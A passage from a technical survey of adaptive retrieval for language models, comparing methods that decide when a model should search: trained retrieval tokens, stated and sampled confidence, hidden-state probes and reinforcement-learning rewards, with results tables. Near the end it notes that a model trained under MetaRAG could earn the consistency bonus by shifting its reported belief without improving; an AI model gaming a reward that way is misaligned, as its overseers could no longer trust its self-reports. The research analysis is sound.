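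Labruna, Campos and Azkune (2024), in *When to Retrieve*, used the same idea to train a model, Adapt-LLM, to emit a retrieval token. To build the training data, they had Llama 2 7B answer each training question without documents. If the answer was right, they added an example pairing the question with the correct answer. If it was wrong, they added two examples. The first pairs the question with the retrieval token, and the second has the question and a passage containing the answer as input and the correct answer as output. This method gave the retrieval label to 75% of the Natural Questions examples and 87% of the SQuAD examples.

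They tested the result on PopQA, using one retrieved passage per search. The version trained on SQuAD scored 38.2%, compared with 36.6% for a model trained to use documents every time and 21.2% for one trained to answer without them. It requested a search on 84% of the questions:

| Adapt-LLM's choice | Share of questions | Accuracy without documents | Accuracy with documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request a search | 83.9% | 9.9% | 33.4% |
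| Answer directly | 16.1% | 62.9% | 57.7% |

Documents helped on questions where the token appeared and hurt on questions where it did not, and a trigger can beat both fixed policies only if this pattern holds. For each group, though, the result for the option Adapt-LLM did not choose comes from one of the separately trained models, so training may explain some of the difference. Of Adapt-LLM's 1.6-point advantage over always searching, about 0.8 points (16.1% of 5.2) came from skipping documents on the questions it answered directly, and the rest came from better answers on questions where both systems searched.

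Labruna and colleagues also compared Adapt-LLM with a popularity threshold, based on page views, on a quarter of PopQA. With the best threshold, Llama 2 7B searched on 99.9% of the questions and scored 36.8%. Adapt-LLM searched on 84% and scored 37.3%. It had no access to page views but still searched less often for popular subjects, which is good evidence that its token partly reflected what the model could answer without a search.

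Adapt-LLM's training labels show whether the model needs help with a question, not whether retrieval will provide it. This was a serious limitation with the retriever it used. On SQuAD's development questions, Adapt-LLM scored 89.4% when given the passage containing the answer, but 22.5% when given the retriever's top result.

### Later work

Newer systems extend both approaches. *Learning to Retrieve and Reason on Knowledge Graph through Active Self-Reflection* (2025) adapts reflection tokens to searches of structured data. *Detecting Knowledge Boundary of Vision Large Language Models by Sampling-Based Inference* (2025) uses a model's own answers to train a separate predictor that decides when to search. A grading model scored sampled answers to questions about images, and the average on one dataset was 3.70 for Qwen-VL and 4.92 for DeepSeek-VL. The same question can therefore get different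 training labels for different models, whereas Self-RAG's critic would give it the same label for every model.

*DeepRAG* (2025) criticizes methods such as Self-RAG for often failing to recognize the limits of the model's knowledge, and explores those limits as the model works through a question step by step. *Self-Routing RAG* (2025) gives further evidence of the problem, since its strongest selective baseline saved only 8% to 15% of searches, with accuracy almost identical to always searching. The paper's own method trains the model to choose between retrieving documents and writing out what it already knows before answering. This cut searches by 20% to 40% and beat the selective baseline's accuracy by 2.1% to 8.5% on three small models. Because writing out knowledge can also improve an answer, the choice of when to search may account for only part of that gain.

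Labels based on a model's past answers can become outdated when its knowledge changes. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) found that standard training on new facts does not update a model's sense of what it knows, and can severely damage that sense. The paper proposes sampling the model's own response, correcting only the wrong part of the answer, and training only on that correction. This reduces the damage, but an operator who adds new facts to a model would still need to check whether an existing retrieval token appears in the right places.

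A model's judgment of what it knows can also depend on how a question is worded. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that correctly named lignite as a brown, fibrous coal, but answered that it did not know when the same question began with "Do you know the answer?" The paper trains models to respond consistently to both forms, but does not use the result to trigger searches. *MetaRAG* (2026) applies a related check during reinforcement learning. At each step, it compares the model's estimate of whether it can answer with its choice to search or answer.

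## Asking the model, sampling it or reading its internal states

Many commercial models do not provide token probabilities, and their users cannot train them to emit a retrieval token. A system can still ask such a model how confident it is, or have it answer the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. With an open model, the system can also examine the hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes for each token at each layer.

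### Prompts against overconfidence

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *When Do LLMs Need Retrieval Augmentation?*, asked five models to answer questions and state whether they were certain. All five were overconfident. GPT-4 answered 49% of the Natural Questions set correctly but reported uncertainty on only 19%. On 37% of the questions, it reported certainty but answered incorrectly.

The researchers then tried several prompts to reduce the overconfidence. In "Punish", they warned the model that it would be punished for being certain of a wrong answer. In "Explain", they asked it to give reasons for its answer. In "Challenge", they disputed the answer, and Llama 2 then reported uncertainty on 97% of the questions. A trigger based on this prompt would therefore search almost every time.

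They used the more promising prompts as triggers on 500 questions from Natural Questions, searching only when the model reported uncertainty. Each search returned one passage from a dense retriever. All figures are percentages.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5, right without searching | GPT-3.5, questions with a search | GPT-3.5, right with those searches | GPT-4, right without searching | GPT-4, questions with a search | GPT-4, right with those searches |
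|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 46.8 | 25.4 | 49.0 | 59.2 | 13.6 | 62.2 |
| Punish | 45.6 | 33.2 | 48.8 | 53.8 | 21.0 | 62.4 |
| Explain | 53.0 | 17.8 | 55.0 | 66.6 | 20.8 | 68.8 |
| Punish and Explain | 53.6 | 22.6 | 55.6 | 65.0 | 33.2 | 67.6 |
| Always search | | 100 | 50.6 | | 100 | 69.8 |

With GPT-3.5, the combined prompt beat always searching by 5 points with less than a quarter as many searches. But the same prompt scored 53.6% without any searches, 3 points above always searching, so the searches added only 2 points. Most of the gain came from asking for an explanation, which was apparently missing from the always-search runs.

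The Punish prompt affected Llama 2 most, raising the share of questions with a search from 14.6% to 71.4% and accuracy from 41.4% to 52.2%. Always searching scored 53.4%. The warning helped this model mainly by making it search more often, and it also lowered the accuracy of unaided answers from 35.2% to 27.6%.

### Stated confidence on three 2026 models

In their July 2026 tests of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, Sah and colleagues also tried a trigger based on a numerical confidence instead of a choice between "certain" and "uncertain". None of the three endpoints exposed usable token probabilities. The researchers reached them all through a single gateway and did not independently verify the model labels. The 3,000 questions came in equal numbers from Natural Questions, TriviaQA, SQuAD, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. For each question, the system went through these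 steps:

1. The model gave a provisional answer without documents, along with a confidence between 0 and 1.
2. If the confidence reached the model's threshold, the system returned that answer.
3. If the confidence was below the threshold or missing, the system searched with the original question and gave the model up to five passages. The model then answered again.

The retriever matched words within a small collection for each dataset, with between about 6,000 and 18,000 documents. These are the averages over all three models:

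| Policy | F1 | Passages per question | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0.401 | 0 | 529 |
| Always search | 0.467 | 4.97 | 1,202 |
| Search on the same number of questions, chosen at random | 0.459 | 3.93 | 1,037 |
| Search when stated confidence is low | 0.483 | 3.95 | 1,540 |
| Oracle | 0.523 | 3.97 | 1,055 |

The random and oracle rows combine saved answers from the two fixed policies, so their token counts exclude the step of asking the model for its confidence.

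The confidence trigger retrieved 20.4% fewer passages than always searching but used 28.2% more tokens, because the model first attempted every question without documents and then answered about 79% of them again with documents. That is roughly 1,600 extra tokens for each search avoided, which could be worthwhile with an expensive search service but not with a cheap local index.

Searching raised the F1 score on 35.4% of the questions. Low confidence only weakly predicted which questions these were, with an AUROC of 0.628.

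### A threshold that almost always fires

For each model, Sah and colleagues chose the confidence threshold that gave the highest F1 on separate questions. The threshold was 1.0 for GPT-5.5 and Gemini and 0.9 for Claude. The system searches when the model's stated confidence is below the threshold, so with a threshold of 1.0 it skips the search only if the model states a confidence of exactly 1.0. GPT-5.5 had an average confidence of 0.849 but almost never stated 1.0, so the system searched on 98.5% of its questions. Gemini stated 1.0 much more often, and the system searched on 62.8% of its questions.

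Claude's threshold of 0.9 led to searches on 75.9% of its questions. Raising it to 1.0 would have increased that to nearly 100%. A confidence of 0.95 can therefore trigger a search for one model but not for another. The selection method also did not penalize searching, which favors a high threshold whenever documents usually help. An operator who pays for each search would probably choose a lower one.

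### Where the gain came from

The confidence trigger had a higher F1 than always searching in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, but only three of the differences were statistically significant. The trigger was significantly better for GPT-5.5 on Natural Questions and Claude on SQuAD, and significantly worse for Gemini on Natural Questions. With the trigger, Gemini searched on only 45.4% of those questions and had an F1 of 0.368, compared with 0.415 when it always searched.

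Most of the differences were small for sets of 500 questions. Sah and colleagues also ran 54 tests, so about three would look significant at the usual 5% level even if none of the policies differed. To account for this, they applied Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. Here, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/54, or about 0.0009, to count as significant.

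Even the significant gain for GPT-5.5 is not good evidence for the trigger. The system skipped a search on six of the 500 questions, which could change the average F1 by at most 0.012, yet the score rose by 0.034. On 2WikiMultihopQA, GPT-5.5 with the trigger searched on every question, yet it scored 0.015 higher than in the run that always searched. Something else must have differed between the runs, perhaps the prompts or chance variation in the answers. GPT-5.5's average gain over always searching was 0.016, the same as the average for all three models, although it skipped almost no searches.

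Recombining the saved answers removes this problem because both policies then use the same text. Among the questions for which Gemini stated a usable confidence, a threshold of 1.0 triggered searches on 62.6% and gave an F1 of 0.500. Always searching also averaged 0.500, and searching on randomly chosen questions at similar rates within each dataset would have given about 0.484. Using Gemini's confidence could therefore avoid more than a third of the searches without changing F1.

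### Strict scoring and apparent overconfidence

The three models' average confidence was 0.849, 0.875 and 0.655, while their exact-match rates were 0.364, 0.375 and 0.232. Taken at face value, these figures show extreme overconfidence, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.43 and 0.53. But exact match can reject a correct answer because of its wording, and if the model was confident in that answer, the rejection counts as overconfidence.

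In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 100 TriviaQA questions and checked for grading errors by hand. They dropped one question with a disputed answer. The automatic scorer had treated "Hazell" and "James Hazell" as different answers, and one reference answer gave the wrong number of Grand Slam titles for Jimmy Connors. After corrections, Claude's accuracy was 92%, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.048, and its AUROC for picking out correct answers was 0.937.

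Claude Sonnet 5 had an F1 of only 0.606 on TriviaQA without searching in Sah and colleagues' test, but it scored 88% in Meyer and colleagues' test before they made any corrections. Mistakes like the Hazell one therefore do not explain the whole gap. Meyer and colleagues also asked for concise answers and accepted every answer variant that TriviaQA lists, which Sah and colleagues may have done differently. The corrected results suggest that Claude was much less overconfident than the exact-match figures imply, though they rest on only eight wrong answers from the model.

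*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) also counted checked variants of each answer as correct and found an ECE of 0.08 to 0.14 for four commercial models without web search. The paper reports that the models became systematically overconfident once they could search, but its figures contradict this. GPT-5 was right 90.7% of the time with search, so overconfidence could add at most 0.093 to its ECE, which was 0.17. The rest would have to come from underconfidence in correct answers.

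The wording of the prompt also affects the confidence a model states. Meyer and colleagues held each answer fixed and asked for the confidence again with an equivalent prompt. For between 4% and 9% of the answers, the stated confidence crossed a threshold of 0.8, so an operator who rewords the prompt should set the threshold again.

### Training a model to state its confidence

An untrained model's stated confidence can be a poor trigger. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, tested such a model on 2,500 questions from five datasets. It stated high confidence so often that it searched on only 13.1% of the questions, and its exact-match score was 21.8%. It scored 25.9% when it never searched and 28.4% when it always searched.

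Guo and colleagues then trained the model by reinforcement learning. If the model states confidence p, the reward is 2p − p² for a correct answer and −p² for a wrong one. When the answer has probability q of being correct, the expected reward is

q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2pq − p²

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence p equals q, its true chance of being right. With q = 0.3, stating 0.3 gives an average reward of 0.09, while stating 0.9 gives −0.27. The maximum average reward is q², so the reward also favors more accurate answers.

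After training, the share of wrong answers with a confidence above 0.5 fell from 88.5% to 3.2%. With its confidence as the trigger, the trained model searched on 48.1% of the questions and reached an exact match of 41.6%, while DRAGIN searched on 76.8% and reached 32.7%.

Better timing cannot account for all of this improvement. On Natural Questions, the trained system scored 52.4% while searching on a quarter of the questions, and the original model scored 29.2% without searching. If training had not changed the unaided answers, about 93% of those searches would have had to correct an error. That is implausible, because searching every time lowered the original model's score to 25.4%. Training probably improved the model's unaided answers or its use of documents. Testing the trained model with a search on every question would show how much the trigger contributed.

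### Agreement among repeated answers

Sampling measures a model's uncertainty without asking the model how sure it is. The system has the model answer the same question several times with random sampling, and it searches if the answers differ too much. For example, four answers to "Who directed *The Piano*?" might be "Jane Campion", "Jane Campion", "Campion" and "Gillian Armstrong".

A simple way to compare two answers is Jaccard similarity, the number of words they share divided by the number of different words they contain between them. The two full names have a similarity of 1, each has a similarity of 0.5 with "Campion", and "Gillian Armstrong" has 0 with all the others. One measure of uncertainty, called Degree Matrix, is 1 minus the average similarity over the full 4 × 4 table, which also compares each answer with itself:

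U = 1 − (4 + 2 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5)) / 16 = 0.50

A classifier that compares meanings would treat "Campion" and "Jane Campion" as the same answer, which would lower U to 0.375. With a threshold of 0.4, the word-based version would start a search and the meaning-based version would not. If all four answers were "Gillian Armstrong", U would be 0 in both versions and the system would accept the wrong answer.

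Meyer and colleagues found that this kind of failure was common. They drew three extra answers per question and measured how many matched the original. All three repeated the mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Claude, well below the 0.956 and 0.937 for stated confidence, which needed no extra answers. However, agreement among three samples can take only four values, and more samples might have separated correct from incorrect answers better.

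Dhole tested agreement between samples as a trigger for retrieval in a FLARE-style loop on 2WikiMultihopQA, using GPT-3's davinci-002 to generate the text. For each drafted sentence, the system estimated uncertainty from several sampled versions. If the uncertainty was too high, the model wrote a question about the missing fact and the system searched for the answer.

A trial on about 25 questions favored two measures. Degree Matrix with Jaccard similarity had an F1 of 0.593, and Eccentricity, which measures how far the answers spread from their common center, had 0.605. Always searching had 0.538 with the same kind of query. This advantage disappeared on 75 questions, averaged over three runs:

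| Trigger | Searches per question | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always search | 4.6 | 0.581 |
| Eccentricity | 2.2 | 0.561 |
| Degree Matrix with Jaccard similarity | 1.9 | 0.524 |

Dhole had chosen these measures because they did well on the small trial, so some decline was likely. The three runs with eccentricity ranged from 0.525 to 0.594, a spread wider than the gap between eccentricity and always searching. The reduction in searches is clearer than any effect on accuracy. However, the repeated sampling adds model calls, and Dhole notes that always searching may be better with a lightweight retriever such as BM25.

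### Checking across languages and models

A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it in every sample. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieve Only When It Needs*, designed Rowen to catch such errors by comparing answers in two languages and from two models. It works as follows:

1. The model reasons through the question and writes a first answer.
2. It rewrites the question in six ways and answers each version in English.
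3. It translates the six versions into Chinese and answers them again. A second model, Qwen-Max, answers the English versions.
4. The main model judges whether each English answer has the same meaning as its Chinese counterpart and as the second model's answer.
5. If agreement is below a threshold, the system searches the web and the main model corrects its first answer.

The agreement score is

Z = Z(languages) + α × Z(models)

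where each Z on the right is the share of the six pairs that agree, and α sets the weight of the second model. If four pairs agree across languages and three agree across models, then with α = 1 the score is 0.67 + 0.50 = 1.17 out of a possible 2.

Rowen's main tests used GPT-3.5, which is now obsolete. One of the datasets was TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. A trained model classified each answer as truthful or not. Rowen raised the share of truthful answers from 47.9% to 59.3%, with searches on 23% of the questions. With the same correction procedure, a consistency check that only compared one model's answers to reworded questions reached 51.0%, with searches on 24.5%. Rowen's cross-language check alone reached 57.4%, and its cross-model check alone reached 56.3%.

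Even after careful tuning, the detection accuracy of Rowen's trigger was only 59.0% on TruthfulQA and 73.0% on StrategyQA. On StrategyQA, answer accuracy rose from 61.4% to 75.6% with searches on only 20% of the questions. If all of that gain came from searching, 71% of the searches would have had to turn a wrong answer into a right one. Some of the gain may have come from the instructions for the first answer, which told the model to check the facts.

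A disagreement between languages can also mean that the model performs worse in one of them. Ding and colleagues left Llama models out of the cross-language tests because those models were weaker in Chinese. For such a model, a correct English answer and a wrong Chinese one could trigger a needless search. The checks also take a lot of computation, since six versions of a question require 18 answers before the system decides whether to search.

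### Hidden states

Comparing hidden states avoids the problem of matching different wordings. SeaKR (Yao, Qi and colleagues, 2024) has a model write 20 continuations of the same text and takes the hidden state at the end of each one, from the model's middle layer. It puts the similarities between these states into a table called a Gram matrix and uses the matrix's determinant as the uncertainty score. The score is higher when the states point in different directions. For two states of length 1 at an angle θ, the determinant is 1 − cos²θ, which is 0.03 at 10 degrees and 0.75 at 60 degrees. The system searches when the score exceeds a threshold.

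SeaKR also uses the score to choose among the retrieved passages, keeping the one that leaves the model least uncertain. In one example, the model drafted a wrong birth date for the filmmaker Alejandro Jodorowsky, and the high uncertainty score triggered a search. The top result did not give the date, but SeaKR chose the second result, which did.

With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, SeaKR's exact match on 2WikiMultihopQA was 30.2%, compared with DRAGIN's 22.4%. Deciding when to search explains little of that lead. In a test on 500 questions, SeaKR scored 31.4%, and a version that searched at every step scored 29.0%. On HotpotQA and Natural Questions, selective searching added only 0.6 and 0.2 points, and choosing passages by uncertainty added more. Replacing the determinant with a score based on token entropy lowered scores by 0.8 to 1.4 points across the three datasets, and Moskvoretskii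 and colleagues later found simpler uncertainty measures competitive with more elaborate methods. SeaKR also needs access to the model's internal states, so it can't be used with most commercial models.

A model can give consistent output without knowing the answer. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CTRLA* that a model may consistently reply "I don't know", which gives low uncertainty even though a search is needed. Their trigger instead measures how far each token's hidden state points in a direction associated with confident statements.

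Dey, Ounis and McDonald (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering*, propose separating missing knowledge from conflicting knowledge. A model may never have learned who coaches Forest Green Rovers, a small English football club, and so needs to search. For Chelsea, it may have learned the names of several past and present coaches. Dey and colleagues suggest more reasoning in such cases to work out which name is the most recent. But if the club has changed coaches since the model's training, only a search can supply the new name.

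They plan to train small predictors, called probes, to estimate both missing and conflicting knowledge from the hidden states in a single pass. One probe would predict how often a fact appeared in the training text, and the other how evenly that text was divided among competing versions of it. Their preliminary experiment used semantic entropy and a token-entropy measure, instead of the probes, to trigger searches for Llama 2 on Natural Questions. The two measures scored 3.3 and 2.1 points higher, respectively, than always searching. These results support selective searching in that setup, but they don't yet show that missing knowledge can be distinguished from conflicting knowledge.

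## Deciding to search inside a reasoning trace

Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. A trace can run to more than 12,000 tokens, and many models can call a search tool at any point in it. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen et al., 2025) describes how search timing developed from systems that search after every step to models that learn by reinforcement learning when to search and what to search for.

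Much of this work builds on Search-R1, a training method from 2025. Its prompt tells the model to reason first and to call a search engine if it lacks some knowledge. When the model writes a query between two special tags, the system runs the search and inserts the results, and the model continues reasoning. *Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2025) explains that in Search-R1 a correct final answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Because this reward doesn't measure uncertainty, the model may learn to search when it is unsure, but it could also learn a simpler habit, such as searching once for every name in the question.

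### How each search changes the next decision

After each search, a model must determine whether its stored knowledge and the documents found so far are enough to answer. In an example from *MetaRAG*, an agent had to find the 2004 film that made the name of an English actor in *Kong: Skull Island*. Its first search returned one passage linking Toby Kebbell to *Dead Man's Shoes* (2004) and another listing him in the cast of *Kong*. These passages contained the answer, but the agent chose Tom Hiddleston, who came first in the cast list. It ran two more searches about Hiddleston's career and answered *The Deep Blue Sea*. Both of those queries named the wrong actor, so a better retriever would not have helped.

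Because one step's error affects later steps, confidence in the individual steps does not give confidence in the final answer. Lin and colleagues show this with two steps that each succeed half the time. Multiplying the probabilities gives a 25% chance that both succeed. If both steps depend on the same coin toss, the true chance is 50%. If one needs heads and the other needs tails, it is zero. A confidence of 0.5 at each step is perfectly calibrated in every case. In general,

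P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates of the two steps and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With success rates of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.5, the chance is 0.72 instead of 0.64. The formula assumes that one failed step ruins the answer, whereas an agent that searches again may recover. In tests on agent runs of up to 50 steps, Lin and colleagues found that the agent's stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

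### Searching between reasoning steps

REALM-Retrieve, which Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When to Retrieve During Reasoning*, introduced in April 2026, leaves the reasoning model unchanged and adds a separate controller that decides when to search. It works as follows:

1. A small classifier splits the trace into reasoning steps. Each step is one complete inference and averages 127 tokens, compared with 23 for a sentence.
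2. At the end of a step, the system computes an uncertainty score.
3. A small network takes the score, the question, the reasoning so far and the record of earlier searches, and outputs a value between 0 and 1. The system searches if this value exceeds 0.65.
4. Another network turns the current step into a query. The retriever returns five passages, and the system keeps only the most relevant sentences, about 27% of the text.
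5. The system adds these sentences after the reasoning so far and tells the model to continue.

REALM-Retrieve therefore always inserts documents between two steps. It leaves the doubtful step in place, whereas FLARE would rewrite the doubtful sentence, so the model has to correct any error later in the trace. Adding documents after the existing text also lets an open model reuse its cached results, which FLARE prevents.

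The uncertainty score has three parts:

score = 0.40 × U(stated) + 0.35 × U(entities) + 0.25 × U(agreement)

For the stated part, the system asks the model to rate its confidence in its current conclusion from 0 to 100. For the entity part, the system looks up the names in the step, and the value is high when the document collection has little or ambiguous information about them. For the agreement part, it compares three alternative continuations of important steps. In one example, the model had to name the director of the film that won Best Picture in the year the Berlin Wall fell. It recalled 1989 with a stated uncertainty of 0.31 and continued reasoning. When it then concluded that the film was *Driving Miss Daisy*, the stated part was 0.68 and the entity part was 0.81. Together they added 0.56 to the score, and the system searched.

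Unlike most triggers, this one is designed to estimate the retrieval benefit. The researchers chose the weights to maximize the score's correlation with that benefit, which reached 0.72. They trained the network in step 3 with a reward equal to the answer's F1 minus penalties for the number of searches and the delay.

In late 2025, commercial interfaces to models like OpenAI's o1 did not let the researchers ask a model for its confidence partway through a trace. For those models, they trained a substitute that estimates uncertainty from the visible text. Its AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.83 for stated confidence on open models.

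The table shows F1 and, in brackets, the average number of searches per question for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model from 2025.

| Method | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 48.7 (0) | 51.2 (0) | 47.3 (0) |
| One search | 59.4 (1.0) | 62.8 (1.0) | 60.1 (1.0) |
| IRCoT | 65.4 (3.4) | 67.9 (4.1) | 66.2 (3.8) |
| FLARE | 62.3 (2.8) | 65.4 (3.2) | 63.7 (2.9) |
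| Search-R1 | 66.8 (2.4) | 69.2 (2.7) | 67.4 (2.5) |
| REALM-Retrieve | 71.2 (1.8) | 71.8 (1.9) | 69.7 (1.7) |

REALM-Retrieve had the highest F1 on all three datasets and made about half as many searches as IRCoT. Its lead over IRCoT on MuSiQue grew from 3.2 points on two-step questions to 8.4 on four-step questions. With the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, it scored 77.8 on MuSiQue, compared with 71.8 for IRCoT.

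The IRCoT baseline's search schedule is unclear. IRCoT is supposed to search after every sentence, and its traces on MuSiQue averaged 11,284 tokens, or roughly 490 sentences of 23 tokens. But it made only 3.4 searches per question, so it must have had a low cap or skipped most of the trace. A system that searched at every reasoning step is a cleaner comparison, but it averaged only 4.2 searches even though MuSiQue traces have about nine steps. That system's F1 was about 63, calculated from the reported F1 per search.

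The best evidence for the trigger comes from a comparison with random triggering, which the original FLARE experiments lacked. When the researchers replaced the uncertainty score with random triggering and kept the average at 1.8 searches, F1 on MuSiQue fell from 71.2 to 62.7. The timing of the searches clearly mattered, but the system builds each query from the current step, so a badly timed search also gets a worse query. Those worse queries probably explain some of the 8.5-point drop, and the model's own confidence accounts for only part of the rest. Removing stated confidence from the score lowered F1 by 2.8 points, removing the entity part lowered it by 2.1, and removing the agreement part lowered it by 0.9.

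### Rewarding confident queries

*Search Wisely* tries to build confidence into the model's own decision to search. Wu, Zhang and colleagues started from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had already been through Search-R1 training and trained it further with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO the model makes several attempts at each question, here five, and training favors the attempts that earn more than the others. Their version, β-GRPO, changes the reward:

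R = 1, if the answer is correct and every search-call token has probability ≥ β

R = 0, otherwise

They set β to 0.4. A correct answer reached through a query with one improbable word earns nothing, like a wrong answer, while a correct answer reached without searching still earns 1.

They tested the model on Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle, a set of 125 multi-hop questions. Average exact match was 34.4%, compared with 30.9% after the same further training with the ordinary reward. The share of searches that left the model's answer to that step unchanged fell from 21.1% to 19.9%. Among steps without a search, the share with a wrong answer fell from 42.0% to 34.7%. This last measure overstates missed retrieval because it includes reasoning errors that no document would fix.

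The token probabilities in this reward mostly measure confidence in the wording of the query. Suppose a model is certain to look up where the guitarist Vivian Campbell comes from, but is equally likely to begin the query with "Vivian", "where" or "nationality". The first word then has a probability of about a third, so the attempt earns no reward even if the answer is right. A model that has no information about a subject can still write a highly probable query by copying the user's question. In the paper's own example, the trained model was asked which country the football club Sul América is in, and it searched for the question almost word for word, with a confidence of 0.99.

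The measure also includes the tag that opens a search call, whose probability partly reflects the decision to search. But a high probability shows only that the model was likely to search at that point, perhaps because it had just written that it would. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that even an agent's confidence that a tool call is warranted can be too high while its confidence in the final answer is too low, or the reverse.

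β-GRPO may have worked for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Clear, predictable queries may simply retrieve better passages. In untrained comparisons, Wu, Zhang and colleagues had found that attempts with more probable queries were more accurate in 10 of 16 combinations of model and dataset and equally accurate in the other six. An easy question could produce both a predictable query and a correct answer. Lowering β to 0.2 also made almost no difference, with an average exact match of 34.1%.

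### Rewarding agreement between belief and action

MetaRAG measures something closer to the decision itself. At each step of a training attempt, the system gives the model the question and everything it has retrieved so far, and asks whether it can answer confidently. The model's belief score is

b = P(Yes) − P(No)

using the probabilities of the two words, scaled to add up to 1. A step is consistent if b is positive and the model answers, or if b is negative and the model searches. The reward for the whole attempt is

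R = C × (1 + 0.1 × share of consistent steps)

where C is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model searches with b = −0.6, searches again with b = 0.2 and then answers correctly with b = 0.9, two of its three steps are consistent and the reward is 1.067. With a wrong answer it would be zero, so the model gains nothing by confidently stopping too early. The bonus is small, but GRPO compares attempts at the same question. When all five are correct, the bonus is the only thing that separates them.

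MetaRAG also changes the prompt. At each step, the system randomly proposes either searching or answering, and the model must check whether the proposal is appropriate before deciding. The belief question is used only during training, but this check is also used afterward.

The table shows average exact match and searches per question on the same seven test sets for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. GiGPO is a reinforcement learning method that assigns credit to individual steps without using the model's belief.

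| Training method | Exact match | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 33.6 | 2.45 |
| β-GRPO (*Search Wisely*) | 35.7 | 1.95 |
| GiGPO | 39.8 | 1.32 |
| MetaRAG without the belief reward | 41.9 | 2.14 |
| MetaRAG | 41.7 | 1.60 |

The paper reports that β-GRPO averaged 2.15 searches, but its figures for the seven datasets average 1.95. On the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, MetaRAG scored 45.4% with 1.74 searches and GiGPO scored 43.9% with 1.25.

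The belief reward cut searches by a quarter and left accuracy almost unchanged. MetaRAG's higher accuracy must therefore come from the rest of the method, probably the check before each decision, since removing that check lowered accuracy to 40.4%. As expected, the model searched less when rewarded only for avoiding needless searches (1.33 searches per question) than when rewarded only for avoiding premature answers (2.56). Raising the belief reward's weight from 0.1 to 0.3 reduced searches to 1.25 per question, but at 0.4 they rose to 1.54, so some of these differences may be chance variation between training runs.

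A model can also earn the bonus by changing its belief instead of its behavior. The probe uses the same model that is being trained, so a model that learned to output "No" before every search and "Yes" before every answer would be perfectly consistent without getting any better at detecting when it needs help. The correctness condition does not rule this out. The researchers tested whether the 7-billion-parameter model had become better at separating questions it could answer from those it could not, using the probability of the text as the signal. Its average AUROC over three datasets was 0.602 after MetaRAG training, compared with 0.595 before training and 0.575 to 0.589 after the other training methods. MetaRAG therefore mainly avoided the small decline seen with the other methods and improved little on the original model.

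An outside model, GLM-5.1, judged that the 3-billion-parameter MetaRAG model answered too early on 30.1% of questions, compared with 35.6% for GiGPO. But MetaRAG also searched about 20% more often, and more searching usually reduces early answers, whatever triggers the searches.

### Whether models search because they are unsure

FLARE and REALM-Retrieve use a hand-written rule that starts a search when the uncertainty score is high. A model that learned to call a search tool has no such rule, and its choices can contradict its own estimate of what it knows. In the Kebbell example, the agent had a belief score of +0.998 when it ran its second search. In another example from *MetaRAG*, the question asked for the nationality of a band's guitarist. The agent's search identified him as Vivian Campbell but did not give his nationality. Its belief score was −0.36, yet it answered "American", the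 nationality of the band. Campbell is Northern Irish. Both agents were trained with GiGPO, which does not reward agreement between belief and action.

In January, *BAPO* (2026) noted that the effectiveness of uncertainty estimates in this kind of search was still unexplored. In October, Sun, Wu and Mao (2026) examined how often models search at different levels of uncertainty in *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable*. They had trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a reward that resembles the retrieval benefit. For each search, the model writes new conclusions to the same step with and without the retrieved passages. The system converts the average token probability of each set into an estimated accuracy, using a curve fitted to 50,000 earlier steps, and rewards the difference. If the model did not search, the system compares the model's estimated accuracy with a fixed reference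 value.

They compared this model with one trained with HiPRAG, whose reward penalizes a search when the model could reach the same conclusion without it. Their model averaged 1.64 searches per question, and 69.3% of its answers contained the accepted answer. HiPRAG's model averaged 1.76 searches, and 67.2% of its answers did. The reduction came from single-step questions, where searches fell by 20.9%, while searches on multi-hop questions rose by 6.6%. At individual steps, the new model searched less often than HiPRAG's when uncertainty was low, and both searched often when it was high.

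This pattern would be expected if uncertainty led to searches, but other explanations fit it too. A model could learn to search for obscure names or long chains of facts because searching usually helped in those cases during training. The model is also most uncertain in those cases, so searching and uncertainty would rise together even if uncertainty did not affect the decision to search. HiPRAG's model searched often when its uncertainty was high, even though its reward contains no measure of uncertainty.

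The conversion to estimated accuracy was also essential. When Sun and colleagues used raw token confidence instead on a 3-billion-parameter model, the average score fell from 65.9% to 61.9%, barely above the 61.2% achieved without any reward for search decisions. Most of the reward's benefit therefore came from estimating how often the model was right at a given level of confidence.

A stronger test would change a model's uncertainty while keeping the question and documents the same, then check whether its searches change. Researchers could alter the hidden states that carry the confidence signal, or teach the model a single fact and see whether it stops looking that fact up. Both methods require access to the model's weights, so outside researchers cannot use them on most commercial assistants.

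## How well confidence tracks what the model knows

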